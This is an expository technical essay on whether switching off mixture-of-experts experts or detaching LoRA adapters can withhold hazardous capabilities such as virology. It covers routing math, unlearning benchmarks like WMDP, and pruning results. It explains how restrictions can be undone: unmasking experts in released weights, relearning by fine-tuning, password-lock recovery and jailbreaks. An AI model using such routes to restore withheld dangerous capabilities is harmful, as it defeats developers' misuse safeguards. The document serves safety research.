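# Disabling experts or adapters as a way to withhold specific capabilities

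## Experts, adapters and what it means to withhold a capability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many are a single block of numerical weights, the same for every user. Others include pieces that an operator can switch off. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, called the base model, to change its behaviour. With either design, developers might be able to confine a dangerous skill, such as virology, to one piece and run that piece only for people with a reason to use it.

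Developers may want to withhold capabilities because some knowledge is dual-use. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a developer who serves one model to everybody either gives some users dangerous help or denies others help they legitimately need. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes separate models for separate users as a "gold standard" for this problem. The developer trains each model on a corpus that leaves out some of the sensitive material (data filtering), so the model without virology is never trained on the virology papers. This is expensive because every combination of permitted skills needs its own training run and its own deployment. Switching off one part of a shared model would be much cheaper. Whether it withholds as much depends on how much of the capability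 remains in the other parts, and on how easily somebody can restore the rest by further training.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In some or all layers, an MoE model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts and a router, a small learned component that scores the experts for each token.

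Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the layer in a common form. Let $x$ be the vector that represents a token when it reaches the layer. The router gives each routed expert a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $p_i$ that sum to one. Only the $k$ experts with the largest weights run. If $K$ is the set of those experts, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i\,E_i(x) + \sum_j S_j(x)$$

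Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of routed expert $i$, and the $S_j$ are shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores.

Suppose a layer has four routed experts with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2. Only the first two experts run, and the layer adds 0.5 times the first output, 0.3 times the second, and the whole output of any shared expert. Some designs apply softmax to the chosen experts only, so their weights sum to one. Real layers have more experts. The model that Wang and colleagues trained has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and it activates eight experts per token, so it uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters at a time.

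The word "expert" is misleading because nobody assigns experts a subject in ordinary training. The router and the experts learn together, with an extra training term that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, and the resulting division of labour need not match any subject a person would name. Each layer also has its own experts and router, so expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 5 in the next. If a model has a "virology expert", it would normally be a collection of sub-networks spread across layers.

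Much of the model is outside the routed experts. Every token passes through the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the attention layers, the shared experts, and the final stage that turns vectors back into predictions. Deleting a routed expert does not change the weights of any of these parts.

### The adapter

The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix $W$ of the base model, which turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. A developer who wants to teach the model something new freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The adapted model then uses

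$$W' = W + BA$$

so that the output becomes $Wx + BAx$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, and together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. That saving is the point of the method, and it lets an operator keep one base model in memory and attach different adapters for different users. It is also a limit. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters of this kind may lack the capacity to learn what a model learns in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a very large corpus.

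### Masking, removal and detachment

"Switching off" covers three operations. Masking stops the system from using a part but leaves its weights in place. In an MoE layer, the operator sets the unwanted expert's routing weight to zero before the selection. In the four-expert example, masking the first expert leaves routing weights of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to one. The second and third experts now run. When a token would have gone to the masked expert, the model sends it to the expert with the next-highest weight rather than stopping or returning an error.

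Removal deletes the expert's weights from the model that the company serves or releases, along with the part of the router that scored it. Wang and colleagues, for example, keep only the experts ranked highest for a domain in each layer, discard the others, and run the result as a standalone model. Masking and removal produce the same outputs if the choice of experts and the rescaling are the same. Changing a setting undoes masking, but undoing removal requires a copy of the missing weights or new training.

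To detach an adapter, the operator drops the term $BAx$. This restores the base model exactly, because training never changed $W$. Some operators add $BA$ into $W$ to save computation, and they must then subtract it or reload the original weights. Detachment therefore returns the operator to a known model, unlike deleting an expert from a jointly trained MoE model, where the remaining experts and the attention layers were trained alongside the deleted one. Detachment does not remove anything the base model learned in pretraining.

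### The comparison with separate services

A capability kept in a separate system is the natural standard of comparison for disabling experts or adapters. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of task-specific services rather than a single general agent. He expects that translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking and military strategy will or readily could run on substantially distinct systems, each of which calls on narrower services.

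Drexler lists task selection and deployment among the ordinary steps of AI development. In discussing defence against hostile AI, he also describes selectively developing security systems and deploying them early. It is easy to infer from his account that leaving a service undeployed withholds a capability, since users cannot send requests to a hacking service that nobody runs. Drexler does not make this claim in either passage.

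Drexler supplies a principle that would support the inference, which is that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and a component cannot pass on information it does not have. The principle only helps if the information is absent from the services that remain, and his main example of a safe service suggests that it may not be. He argues that machine translation gets better as the system takes in more knowledge of the world, including technical subjects, yet the task stays narrow. That is reassuring if the worry is a system that pursues its own goals, but less so if the aim is to withhold a capability. A service that translates chemistry papers well has probably absorbed a fair amount of chemistry, and declining to deploy a separate chemistry service does not remove that knowledge.

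So the demanding comparison is with a service whose developer kept the target knowledge (the knowledge or skill to be withheld) out of everything else the user can reach. Roland and colleagues' separately trained, data-filtered models are meant to provide this. Drexler doubted that experts would divide so neatly. Writing about the MoE translation systems of the time, he noted that they can use specialised expertise without the kind of clear domain boundaries that might support safety mechanisms. He expected the best partition to be soft, and to serve efficiency rather than restrict any part.

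### What the user holds

The same switched-off part can be a serious obstacle for one user and no obstacle for another, depending on the access each has.

A user with prompt-only access sends text and receives text, perhaps with the probabilities of the candidate tokens. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this setting for its main test, in which an adversary sees the model's outputs but not its internal activations. Such a user can try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse. A jailbreak can draw on whatever the running parts of the model contain, but it cannot run an expert that the operator has masked. Masking is therefore as effective as removal against this user, unless the operator's access controls fail.

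In hosted fine-tuning, the user uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the user sends prompts to that copy without holding the weights. The training changes the model's remaining parts, which prompting cannot do. The company still has some control, because it can inspect the examples and decide which parts the training may update. As a further safeguard, Li and colleagues propose that the company apply unlearning (a change to a finished model's weights that suppresses target knowledge) after the user's fine-tuning and before it serves the model. They also propose full access for approved users such as virologists and security professionals, which would require the company to check who its customers are and what they intend.

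Another kind of user has the model's weights, usually because the developer has published them. This user can fine-tune the model as much as their budget and time allow, and nobody monitors the training data. Masking an expert doesn't withhold its capability from this user, because the expert is still in the downloaded file and the user can restore the route to it. A detached adapter is withheld only if the developer left it out of the release. Removing weights before release keeps them out of the user's reach, at least until someone leaks them or trains a substitute. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning method does not stop a user from teaching hazardous knowledge back to an open model.

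### How researchers measure removal

The first measurement is the score on a test of the target knowledge. For hazardous subjects, that test is very often WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues built it from four-choice questions. In their March 2024 paper they report 4,157 of them (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry), though other papers give a total of 3,668. Publishing real weapons knowledge would itself be hazardous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. To check that this proxy works, the team held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

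For each question, the model's answer is the letter (A, B, C or D) to which it gives the highest score. Random guessing gets about 25% of the questions right. Li and colleagues read a low score on the test as a sign that a model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan.

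A score of about 25% does not show that a model has lost the knowledge. A model that answers "A" to everything also scores about 25%, and so may a model whose weights still hold the facts but whose last few layers no longer turn them into the right letter. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model still has some grip on the right answers, since it would need that to avoid them so reliably. To check whether the information is still there, Li and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the correct answer from the model's internal activations. They train it on half of the questions and test it on the other half. After their unlearning method, the probe does only slightly better than chance, and they conclude that the method has not merely hidden the information. That conclusion seems too strong. A failed linear probe rules out only knowledge that a linear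 classifier can read at a given layer, and the same paper reports that open models can relearn what the method took away.

A method can pass the first measurement by damaging the whole model, so researchers also test general capability, often with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. One older unlearning method in Li and colleagues' comparison lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's WMDP biology score only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. An overall MMLU score can also hide losses in particular subjects. The team's own method lowered the same model's overall score by just 1.5 points, but performance dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the target. Legitimate users in those fields would presumably be affected most.

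Neither score establishes how a model should perform after a successful removal, because a model can do fairly well on material it was never trained on. Researchers therefore add a third measurement, the comparison with a data-filtered model. Roland and colleagues express this comparison in terms of training compute. They take an ordinary model trained on all the data and find the point in its training at which it predicted the target text as well as the model under test does. The "compute ratio" is the share of the full training compute used by that point, so a model that has lost nothing scores 1. In one of their experiments, on synthetic children's stories, a filtered model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because those stories have most of their content in common with other stories. Zero would therefore be the wrong target here, and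 a reduced model (one with the part switched off) that scored far below 0.65 might well be damaged, or suppressing something it could still do.

The fourth measurement is the relearning test, which fine-tunes the reduced model on a little of the target material and measures how much of the capability comes back. In their tests on realistic dual-use subjects, Roland and colleagues use 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, and record the best result the model reaches at any point in the fine-tuning. They give every method the same sample. Any competent model learns something from half a million tokens, so the reduced model's result has to be compared with that of the data-filtered model after the same fine-tuning. If the reduced model gets much further, some of the target knowledge was probably still in its weights. Half a million tokens represents an adversary with limited means,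 and Roland and colleagues expect that with substantially more data or compute, even a data-filtered model would recover part of the capability.

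## What switching off a part guarantees by design

We can work out some effects of switching off a part from how these networks compute, without running any tests. A layer with four experts is enough to show most of them.

### A layer with one expert masked

Suppose the router gives the four experts scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0 for some token, and the layer runs two experts per token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, use a simple rule to turn scores into weights: keep the two highest scores and apply softmax to those alone. The weights are then

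$$g_1 = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.62, \qquad g_2 = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.38$$

and the layer's output is $0.62\,E_1(x) + 0.38\,E_2(x)$.

Now suppose the first expert handles much of the model's virology, and the operator masks it. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) masks an expert by setting its score to a large negative number before the layer picks its top two experts. The highest remaining scores are 1.5 and 1.0. Softmax over two scores depends only on the gap between them, which is still 0.5, so the weights are still 0.62 and 0.38. The output becomes $0.62\,E_2(x) + 0.38\,E_3(x)$.

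The token still passes through two experts whose weights sum to one. An ordinary MoE layer already drops every expert outside the top $k$ by setting its score to minus infinity, as *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes, so a masked expert is computationally the same as one that scored too low to be selected. The operator could mask the second expert too, and the token would then go to the third and fourth, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A token gets fewer than $k$ experts only when fewer than $k$ remain unmasked.

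Researchers who study pruning, which deletes experts to save memory, have worked out the general case. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, prove that under this rule the remaining experts gain exactly the weight that the removed ones held. In the example, the second expert gains 0.24 and the third gains 0.38, for a total of 0.62. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) adds that the newly selected experts have less total weight than the removed ones had. Here the third expert is the only new one, and it receives 0.38 of the 0.62. The other 0.24 goes to the second expert, which the token was already using.

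Yang and colleagues also show that if no expert's output is larger than $B$, the layer's output changes by at most $2B$ times the removed weight. That is about $1.24B$ for this token, and zero for a token that would not have used the masked expert. This upper limit is useful to somebody who wants to save memory, but withholding virology requires a lower limit, which the architecture doesn't provide. If the second and third experts compute something close to what the first one did, the output hardly changes.

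The remaining experts do not always run at full strength, because some routers do not rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) examines two open models trained this way, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In such a router, softmax runs over all four scores in the example, and the top two experts get 0.47 and 0.29, a total of 0.76. After masking the first expert, the operator can leave the second and third at their original weights (0.29 and 0.17, a total of 0.46) or rescale as if the first had never existed (0.55 and 0.33, a total of 0.88). The experts' combined contribution can therefore end up weaker or stronger than before. Ali and colleagues tried both options on these two models and on two whose training did rescale. With half the experts deleted, the option that matched training worked better on all four models. An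 operator can choose whichever option works best for the reduced model, and the layer keeps running under either one.

A token continues through the model even if no expert processes it. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), when too many tokens are sent to one expert, the surplus skips the layer through the residual connection, a path that carries each token's vector around the layer unchanged. Sending tokens to their second-choice expert could degrade performance, though the paper offers this only as a suspicion. It seems reasonable to expect the same of masking, but the user would still get an answer, which they wouldn't from a service that was never deployed.

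Masking guarantees only that the masked expert's weights play no part in the output. A prompt can change the router's scores, but the mask overrides the masked expert's score whatever it is. This holds only for a hard mask. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis* also tries a soft mask that subtracts 2 or 5 from the expert's score. In the example, subtracting 2 would lower the first expert's score to 0 and keep it from being selected, but a token that scored it at 4.0 would still reach it. An operator who uses masks for access control should presumably run the same check that the paper runs on its hard masks, which confirms that the masked experts received no tokens.

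### The base model after detachment

Detaching a LoRA adapter gives a stronger guarantee, because it restores the base model exactly. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts training with $B$ set to zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Detaching the adapter undoes everything it learned after that.

The base model's capabilities depend on its pretraining. If it trained on thousands of virology papers, a virology adapter may have made its answers more precise or more practical, and detaching the adapter removes only that improvement. In Roland and colleagues' adapter experiments, the base model trained without the four restricted subjects, so they group this design with data filtering, as a way of never teaching the shared model the capability. This grouping depends on good labels, because the base model also trains on any virology paper that nobody has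 labelled, and learns from it.

Removing an adapter restores the base model exactly, which can also work against the operator. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions Locket, a system whose adapters teach a model to refuse questions about a locked feature. Detaching one of those adapters restores the capability.

### What joint training leaves in the other parts

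An ordinary MoE model has no such base model to return to, because its experts and router train together on all the data (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FlexOlmo*).

The four-expert example shows why this matters. Go back to the virology token before anyone masked anything, and suppose it appeared in training. Training corrects each component according to its influence on the prediction error $L$. Since the layer's output $y$ is a weighted sum, the correction that reaches each active expert's output is

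$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i(x)} = g_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

The first expert received 62% of the correction and the second received 38%, so the second expert, which carries most of the weight after masking, has already trained on this token. The third expert learned nothing from it, but would have learned from any other virology token for which the router ranked it in the top two. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* notes that corrections also flow through the router to its inputs, so they reach the attention layers and the embeddings. Every virology token in the corpus helped shape those parts, and masking an expert doesn't change them.

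The trace would matter less if one set of experts handled nearly all the virology. Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of specialisation in Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, by counting which experts processed text from different sources. In the first, middle and last layers, the counts were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only the counts for a set of synthetic mathematics problems were slightly different. Routing seemed to depend more on syntax than on subject. For instance, indentation in code always went to the same experts. Newer models with many small experts may divide the work more by subject. Yang and colleagues report that in Qwen3-30B-A3B the experts used most for web text can differ substantially from those used most for code. But routing counts cannot show whether the experts that process most of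 the code are the only ones able to.

### Guarantees about data and about capability

Detaching an adapter guarantees that the documents used to train it have not influenced any weight still in use. Removing one of FlexOlmo's experts, which train separately against a frozen public model, guarantees the same for that expert's documents. This guarantee about data is easy to confuse with a guarantee about capability, which would mean that the reduced model cannot do a certain task, however the user asks.

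Other documents may teach the same thing, though. A data guarantee is enough for a newspaper that wants its articles out of a model, even if the model can still describe the same events from other reports. Removing a collection of virology papers does much less for a developer who wants virology out of a model if textbooks and lecture notes stayed in the public corpus. Failed tests also don't show that the data no longer influences the model. A model that has learned to refuse virology questions may fail every test of the subject while its weights still depend on all the virology papers.

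The two guarantees also need different evidence. A developer can establish the data guarantee by checking which documents updated which weights during training. The capability guarantee covers every prompt a user might write, so a finite set of tests can support it but not prove it.

### Three conditions for denial

A switch that really denied a capability would have to meet three conditions:

- **No trace.** The target data has not shaped any part that still runs.
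- **No substitute.** The remaining parts cannot do the same job with what they learned elsewhere.
- **No resupply.** The user cannot put back what is missing, whether with documents, tools or further training.

A jointly trained MoE model fails the no-trace condition for the reasons above. A trace is harmless if no prompt and no amount of training can draw it out, but it's hard to see how a developer would establish that. An adapter on a properly filtered base model, by contrast, meets the no-trace condition by construction.

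No architecture guarantees the no-substitute condition, since it depends on the subject being withheld. El Feghali and colleagues tested their method on 400 invented biographies, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. Nothing else in a training corpus would help a model infer an invented person's salary. But a model that has learned cell biology, chemistry and general laboratory practice has already learned much of virology. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a target capability overlaps heavily with capabilities the developer wants to keep, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. Their filtered story model showed a mild form of this overlap when it did fairly well on a topic it had never trained on.

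The no-resupply condition applies to the user as well as the network. A model that contains nothing from virology papers may still read well enough to use one that a user pastes in. An operator can limit this by restricting uploads, tools and fine-tuning. Switching off an expert or an adapter does not limit it, and neither does declining to deploy a service if the user can take the same papers to a general assistant.

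The following comparison assumes that each user can still reach the provider's other models at the same level of access.

| What the provider does | Prompt-only access | Hosted fine-tuning | User holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks an expert in a jointly trained MoE model | The expert is unreachable, but parts that trained beside it still answer | Training can build on those parts | The user unmasks the expert |
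| Deletes that expert | Same as masking | Same as masking | The expert is gone, and the user can train the other parts |
| Withholds an adapter | The base model answers from its pretraining | Training can build on the base model | Same, with nobody checking the training data |
| Withholds a service that shares a base model with the others | Same as withholding an adapter | Same as withholding an adapter | Same as withholding an adapter |
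| Withholds a service and keeps the target data out of all the others | The others have only related knowledge to draw on | The user must teach the subject itself | Same, with nobody checking the training data |

A hard mask excludes an expert after the router has produced its scores, so a user who trains the router through hosted fine-tuning to favour that expert still cannot activate it. Under a soft mask, the same training could raise the expert's score enough to overcome the penalty.

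Users who hold a model's weights can undo masking by turning the masked part back on. El Feghali and colleagues try to prevent this by publishing all the weights but keeping back a secret key, which specifies how to rearrange about 5% of them. Only the rearranged model has the private capability. In the biography test, a model with 180 million parameters recalled all 400 people with the key and none without it. Random portions of the key were nearly useless until they covered more than 90% of it. This is evidence that a provider might be able to publish a model and still control access to one of its capabilities, though the team tried only three kinds of attack on small models and offers no proof of security. Invented biographies are also an easy case, since they automatically meet the no-substitute condition.

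### How far the analogy with non-deployment holds

For users who can only send prompts, there is a strong case for treating a disabled part like an undeployed service. In both cases the provider controls whether it runs, and a prompt cannot call weights that are absent from the running system. With a password lock, by contrast, developers train a model to hide a capability unless a secret phrase appears in the prompt. El Feghali and colleagues point out that this puts the credential in the model's input while the capability stays in the weights, and they cite earlier work in which a few demonstrations were enough to recover the capability. Masking, deletion and detachment avoid that weakness and let the provider switch the part on for an approved user without exposing it to everyone else.

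This establishes that the user cannot reach the disabled part, but not that the user cannot reach the capability. A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that leaving a service undeployed often doesn't establish that either. Hu and colleagues write a fine-tuned model as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Phi_0$ is the pretrained weights and $\Delta\Phi$ is the change that fine-tuning makes. A model with an adapter has the same form. If a company builds a chemistry service and a translation service from one base model and deploys only the translation service, it leaves out the chemistry $\Delta\Phi$. The translation service still runs on $\Phi_0$, with all the chemistry it contains, just as the base model still runs after an adapter is detached.

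Sharing a base model also saves storage when a provider runs many services. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, would take about 354 gigabytes with small adapters and about 35 terabytes as full copies. A provider with many specialised services therefore has good reason to build them on the same base model. The "separate" services in the comparison may then be adapters too, in which case leaving one undeployed withholds only what its fine-tuning added. Leaving out an adapter would withhold more if the base model were filtered.

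The analogy still partly fails, at least for experts in a jointly trained model. Leaving a service undeployed doesn't affect the other services, but masking an expert changes the vector of every token that would have used it, on any subject. The changed vectors then enter later layers, where they can change which experts the routers choose. The effect is also harder to notice than a missing service, which produces an error that both the user and the operator can see. The reduced model still returns a fluent reply, and the operator has to test the model to find out whether its replies are worse than before or just as good.

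## What happens when experts are removed from ordinary mixture-of-experts models

Masking or deleting an expert in an ordinary MoE model leaves in place the parts trained alongside it, and only experiments can show how much those parts can still do. Most of the relevant experiments had another purpose, usually to shrink a model or to find out what its experts do, so they provide only indirect evidence about withholding a capability.

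### What ordinary experts specialise in

To switch off virology, an operator would want experts that handle virology and little else. Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in a standard MoE model, which they trained as a baseline for their own model, EMO. They recorded the baseline's routing weights for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped tokens with similar routing into 32 clusters. The clusters matched kinds of words, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document fell into many clusters. The word "of" probably uses much the same experts in a virology paper as in a recipe.

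Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, think that experts do more than process particular words but are much narrower than whole subjects. They labelled hundreds of experts automatically, using one language model to propose a description of each expert from passages that activated it and another to test the description on new passages. The typical expert performed a small task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for many scientific papers. Such an expert may work in only one domain without holding that domain's knowledge. A model that lost it might format equations badly but would presumably keep all its mathematical knowledge. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert covers a scattered set of such small features from different domains. Under any of these accounts, an operator would not find an expert dedicated to virology.

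In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain why routing need not follow subject matter. The router computes its scores by a linear map from the token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Tokens with different vectors can still go to the same experts. Experts therefore specialise according to how the model arranges its vectors, which may not match any human category.

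They also found a problem with choosing experts by watching the router. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the model used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but the model's output collapsed once it began to write its answer. An operator who feeds in virology questions and notes which experts respond could therefore miss the experts that help to write the answers. A model without gpt-oss's reasoning format showed no comparable collapse.

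Subjects do leave a pattern inside the experts. An expert first turns a token's vector into another list of numbers, often called neurons, and then adds up one output vector per neuron:

$$E_i(x) = \sum_j h_{ij}(x)\,w_{ij}$$

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, score each neuron's importance for a domain by adding up its contributions over a sample $D$ of the domain's tokens:

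$$I_{ij}(D) = \lVert w_{ij} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(p_i(t)\,h_{ij}(t)\big)^2}$$

A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active on those tokens, has a large output vector, and belongs to an expert that the router weights heavily. The team took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six open models. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains.

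These domain neurons are spread over many experts that also serve other domains. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, about 16% of experts (roughly 21 per layer) held a disproportionate share of the neurons exclusive to a given domain. Together they held 83% of those neurons. Deleting all of these experts would also remove neurons that other domains use, and would leave 17% of the exclusive neurons in place.

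### EMO and the experts a subject needs

Wang and colleagues designed EMO to make experts follow subjects more closely. Their idea is that the tokens of one document usually share a subject, so they should share experts too. During training, the router averages its weights over all $T$ tokens of a document and puts the $d$ experts with the highest averages into a pool:

$$\mathcal{D} = \operatorname{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

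The model then routes each token only to experts in this pool. If the pool has 32 experts, a biology document can use only those 32, while a legal document may use a different set. The developers supply no subject labels. They vary the pool size at random from document to document so the finished model works with subsets of many sizes. They also had to change the training term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. When computed over a few documents at a time, it pushed tokens from the same document toward different experts, so they computed it over many documents at once.

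The team trained EMO, which has 128 experts per layer, on a trillion tokens, and trained a standard MoE model on the same data for comparison. With all their experts in place, the two models performed about equally well on MMLU (42.8% for EMO and 42.4% for the standard model), though EMO was slightly worse on tasks that require written answers. The same clustering that had found prepositions in the standard model found topics in EMO, such as health and US politics.

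For each group of MMLU subjects, the team then kept only the experts with the highest average routing weights on sample questions. EMO's score fell by about 1 point, to 41.4%, with 32 of the 128 experts left, and to 39.9% with 16. The standard model lost more than 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 with 16. Guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point loss removes most of the standard model's lead over guessing. The team also gave a finished standard model 50 billion tokens of extra training with document pools. It then scored 42.3% with all its experts and 38.8% with 32, so developers may be able to add some of this structure after standard training.

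In these experiments, the team tested biology by keeping the biology experts and deleting the others. The results don't predict whether an operator could withhold biology by deleting the biology experts and keeping the others. Suppose two separate groups of experts can each answer biology questions. Keeping only one group would preserve biology, which looks like excellent modularity, but the model could still answer biology questions if that group were deleted, because the other group would remain.

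Some indirect evidence suggests that EMO's experts are less interchangeable than that. When Wang and colleagues kept random experts instead of the relevant ones, performance quickly approached guessing as the subset shrank. Small subsets also did poorly on MMLU's miscellaneous questions, and they take this as evidence that capabilities are located in particular groups of experts. But a small random subset may be bad at everything, and an operator who withholds one subject might keep 96 experts rather than 32.

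Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could use EMO to switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a children's application, or to make biomedical expertise available only under certain conditions. They offer this as a possible alternative to filtering the training data, but they do not test it. EMO's shared expert would also keep running. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that deleting a shared expert damages a model's predictions far more than deleting a routed one, so the operator could hardly switch off the shared expert too.

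### When the target survives

An operator who deletes experts to withhold a capability can leave it intact or remove other capabilities along with it. The capability often survives when the operator deletes only a few experts.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) measures how much worse OLMoE predicts the next token after losing the experts that its router weighted most heavily for that token. When seven of these experts were removed from one layer, the median rise in prediction error was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, so the correct token typically kept at least 98% of its original probability. In the last layer, however, the error rose by 2.6 nats or more on 5% of tokens, which divides the correct token's probability by about 14 or more. An average over ordinary text could therefore hide damage to a few specialised facts, or make a harmful removal look safe.

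*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tests whether deleting one expert that the model normally uses for a concept, such as religion or clock times, hurts that concept more than deleting a similar but unrelated expert. On 64 prompts per concept, it did not reliably do so. The rest of the model may have compensated. The intervention was also mild, affecting only a single layer, and the model began with a probability of 99.98% on clock times, which left little room for a drop.

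Deleting more experts has a clearer effect, though it varies by model. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers blocked the ten experts that each model used most when naming a country's capital. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Mixtral fell from 1.0 to 0.93, OLMoE from 1.0 to 0.76, and Qwen1.5-MoE from 0.71 to 0.40. All three models could still often produce the capital or at least rank it highly.

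Far larger deletions can leave a capability intact if somebody chooses the experts with that aim. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, delete the experts that contribute least to the layer's output. To score expert $i$, they multiply its routing weight by the size of its output and average the result over the $n_i$ tokens that the router sends to it:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} p_i(t)\,\lVert E_i(x_t)\rVert$$

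Because the score is averaged only over the tokens an expert processes, an expert that runs rarely but contributes a lot when it does scores high and is kept. The team used this method to delete half the experts in each MoE layer of two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, without retraining.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder, all experts | Qwen3-Coder, half removed | Kimi-K2, all experts | Kimi-K2, half removed |
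|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 63.6% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Using tools | 69.0% | 67.4% | 66.6% | 56.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Code generation hardly changed, although Kimi-K2 got considerably worse at other tasks. An operator could therefore delete a great many experts from these models with little effect on their coding ability. But the deleted experts were the ones code needs least, and someone trying to withhold coding ability would delete the ones it needs most. The choice of experts matters a great deal, since Qwen3-Coder's code score fell to 1% when Lasby and colleagues instead deleted the least-used half of its experts.

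The text used to score the experts also matters. When the team used general web text rather than code, coding scores collapsed, to 0% in some models, while multiple-choice scores were slightly higher than when it used code. Several of these models could no longer produce coherent output at all, so some of the apparent loss of programming skill was probably a loss of the ability to write anything long. Multiple-choice tests don't detect this because they don't require the model to write anything.

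Smaller models seem to tolerate the loss of experts less well. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) deleted half the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, choosing those that mattered least for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Even with their best criterion for choosing whole experts, the model's GSM8K score fell from 35.9% to 18.0%. When they applied the same criterion to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a different set of reasoning examples, its average over six maths and science tests rose from 51.3% to 60.6%. More than half of that gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 61.9% to 93.4%. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to how much redundancy an operator will find in another.

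### When other capabilities go too

An operator could skip the redundant experts and disable those that contribute most. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports that, in one MoE layer, deleting the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by only 14%. Deleting a single important expert lowered it by about as much, and deleting the top 40 reduced it to zero.

An expert can be important for arithmetic because the model needs it for all kinds of tasks. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts whose deletion makes Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose the ability to reason. The same experts stood out on English text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code. If an operator deleted them while looking for the maths experts, the maths score would fall, but so would scores on many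 other tasks.

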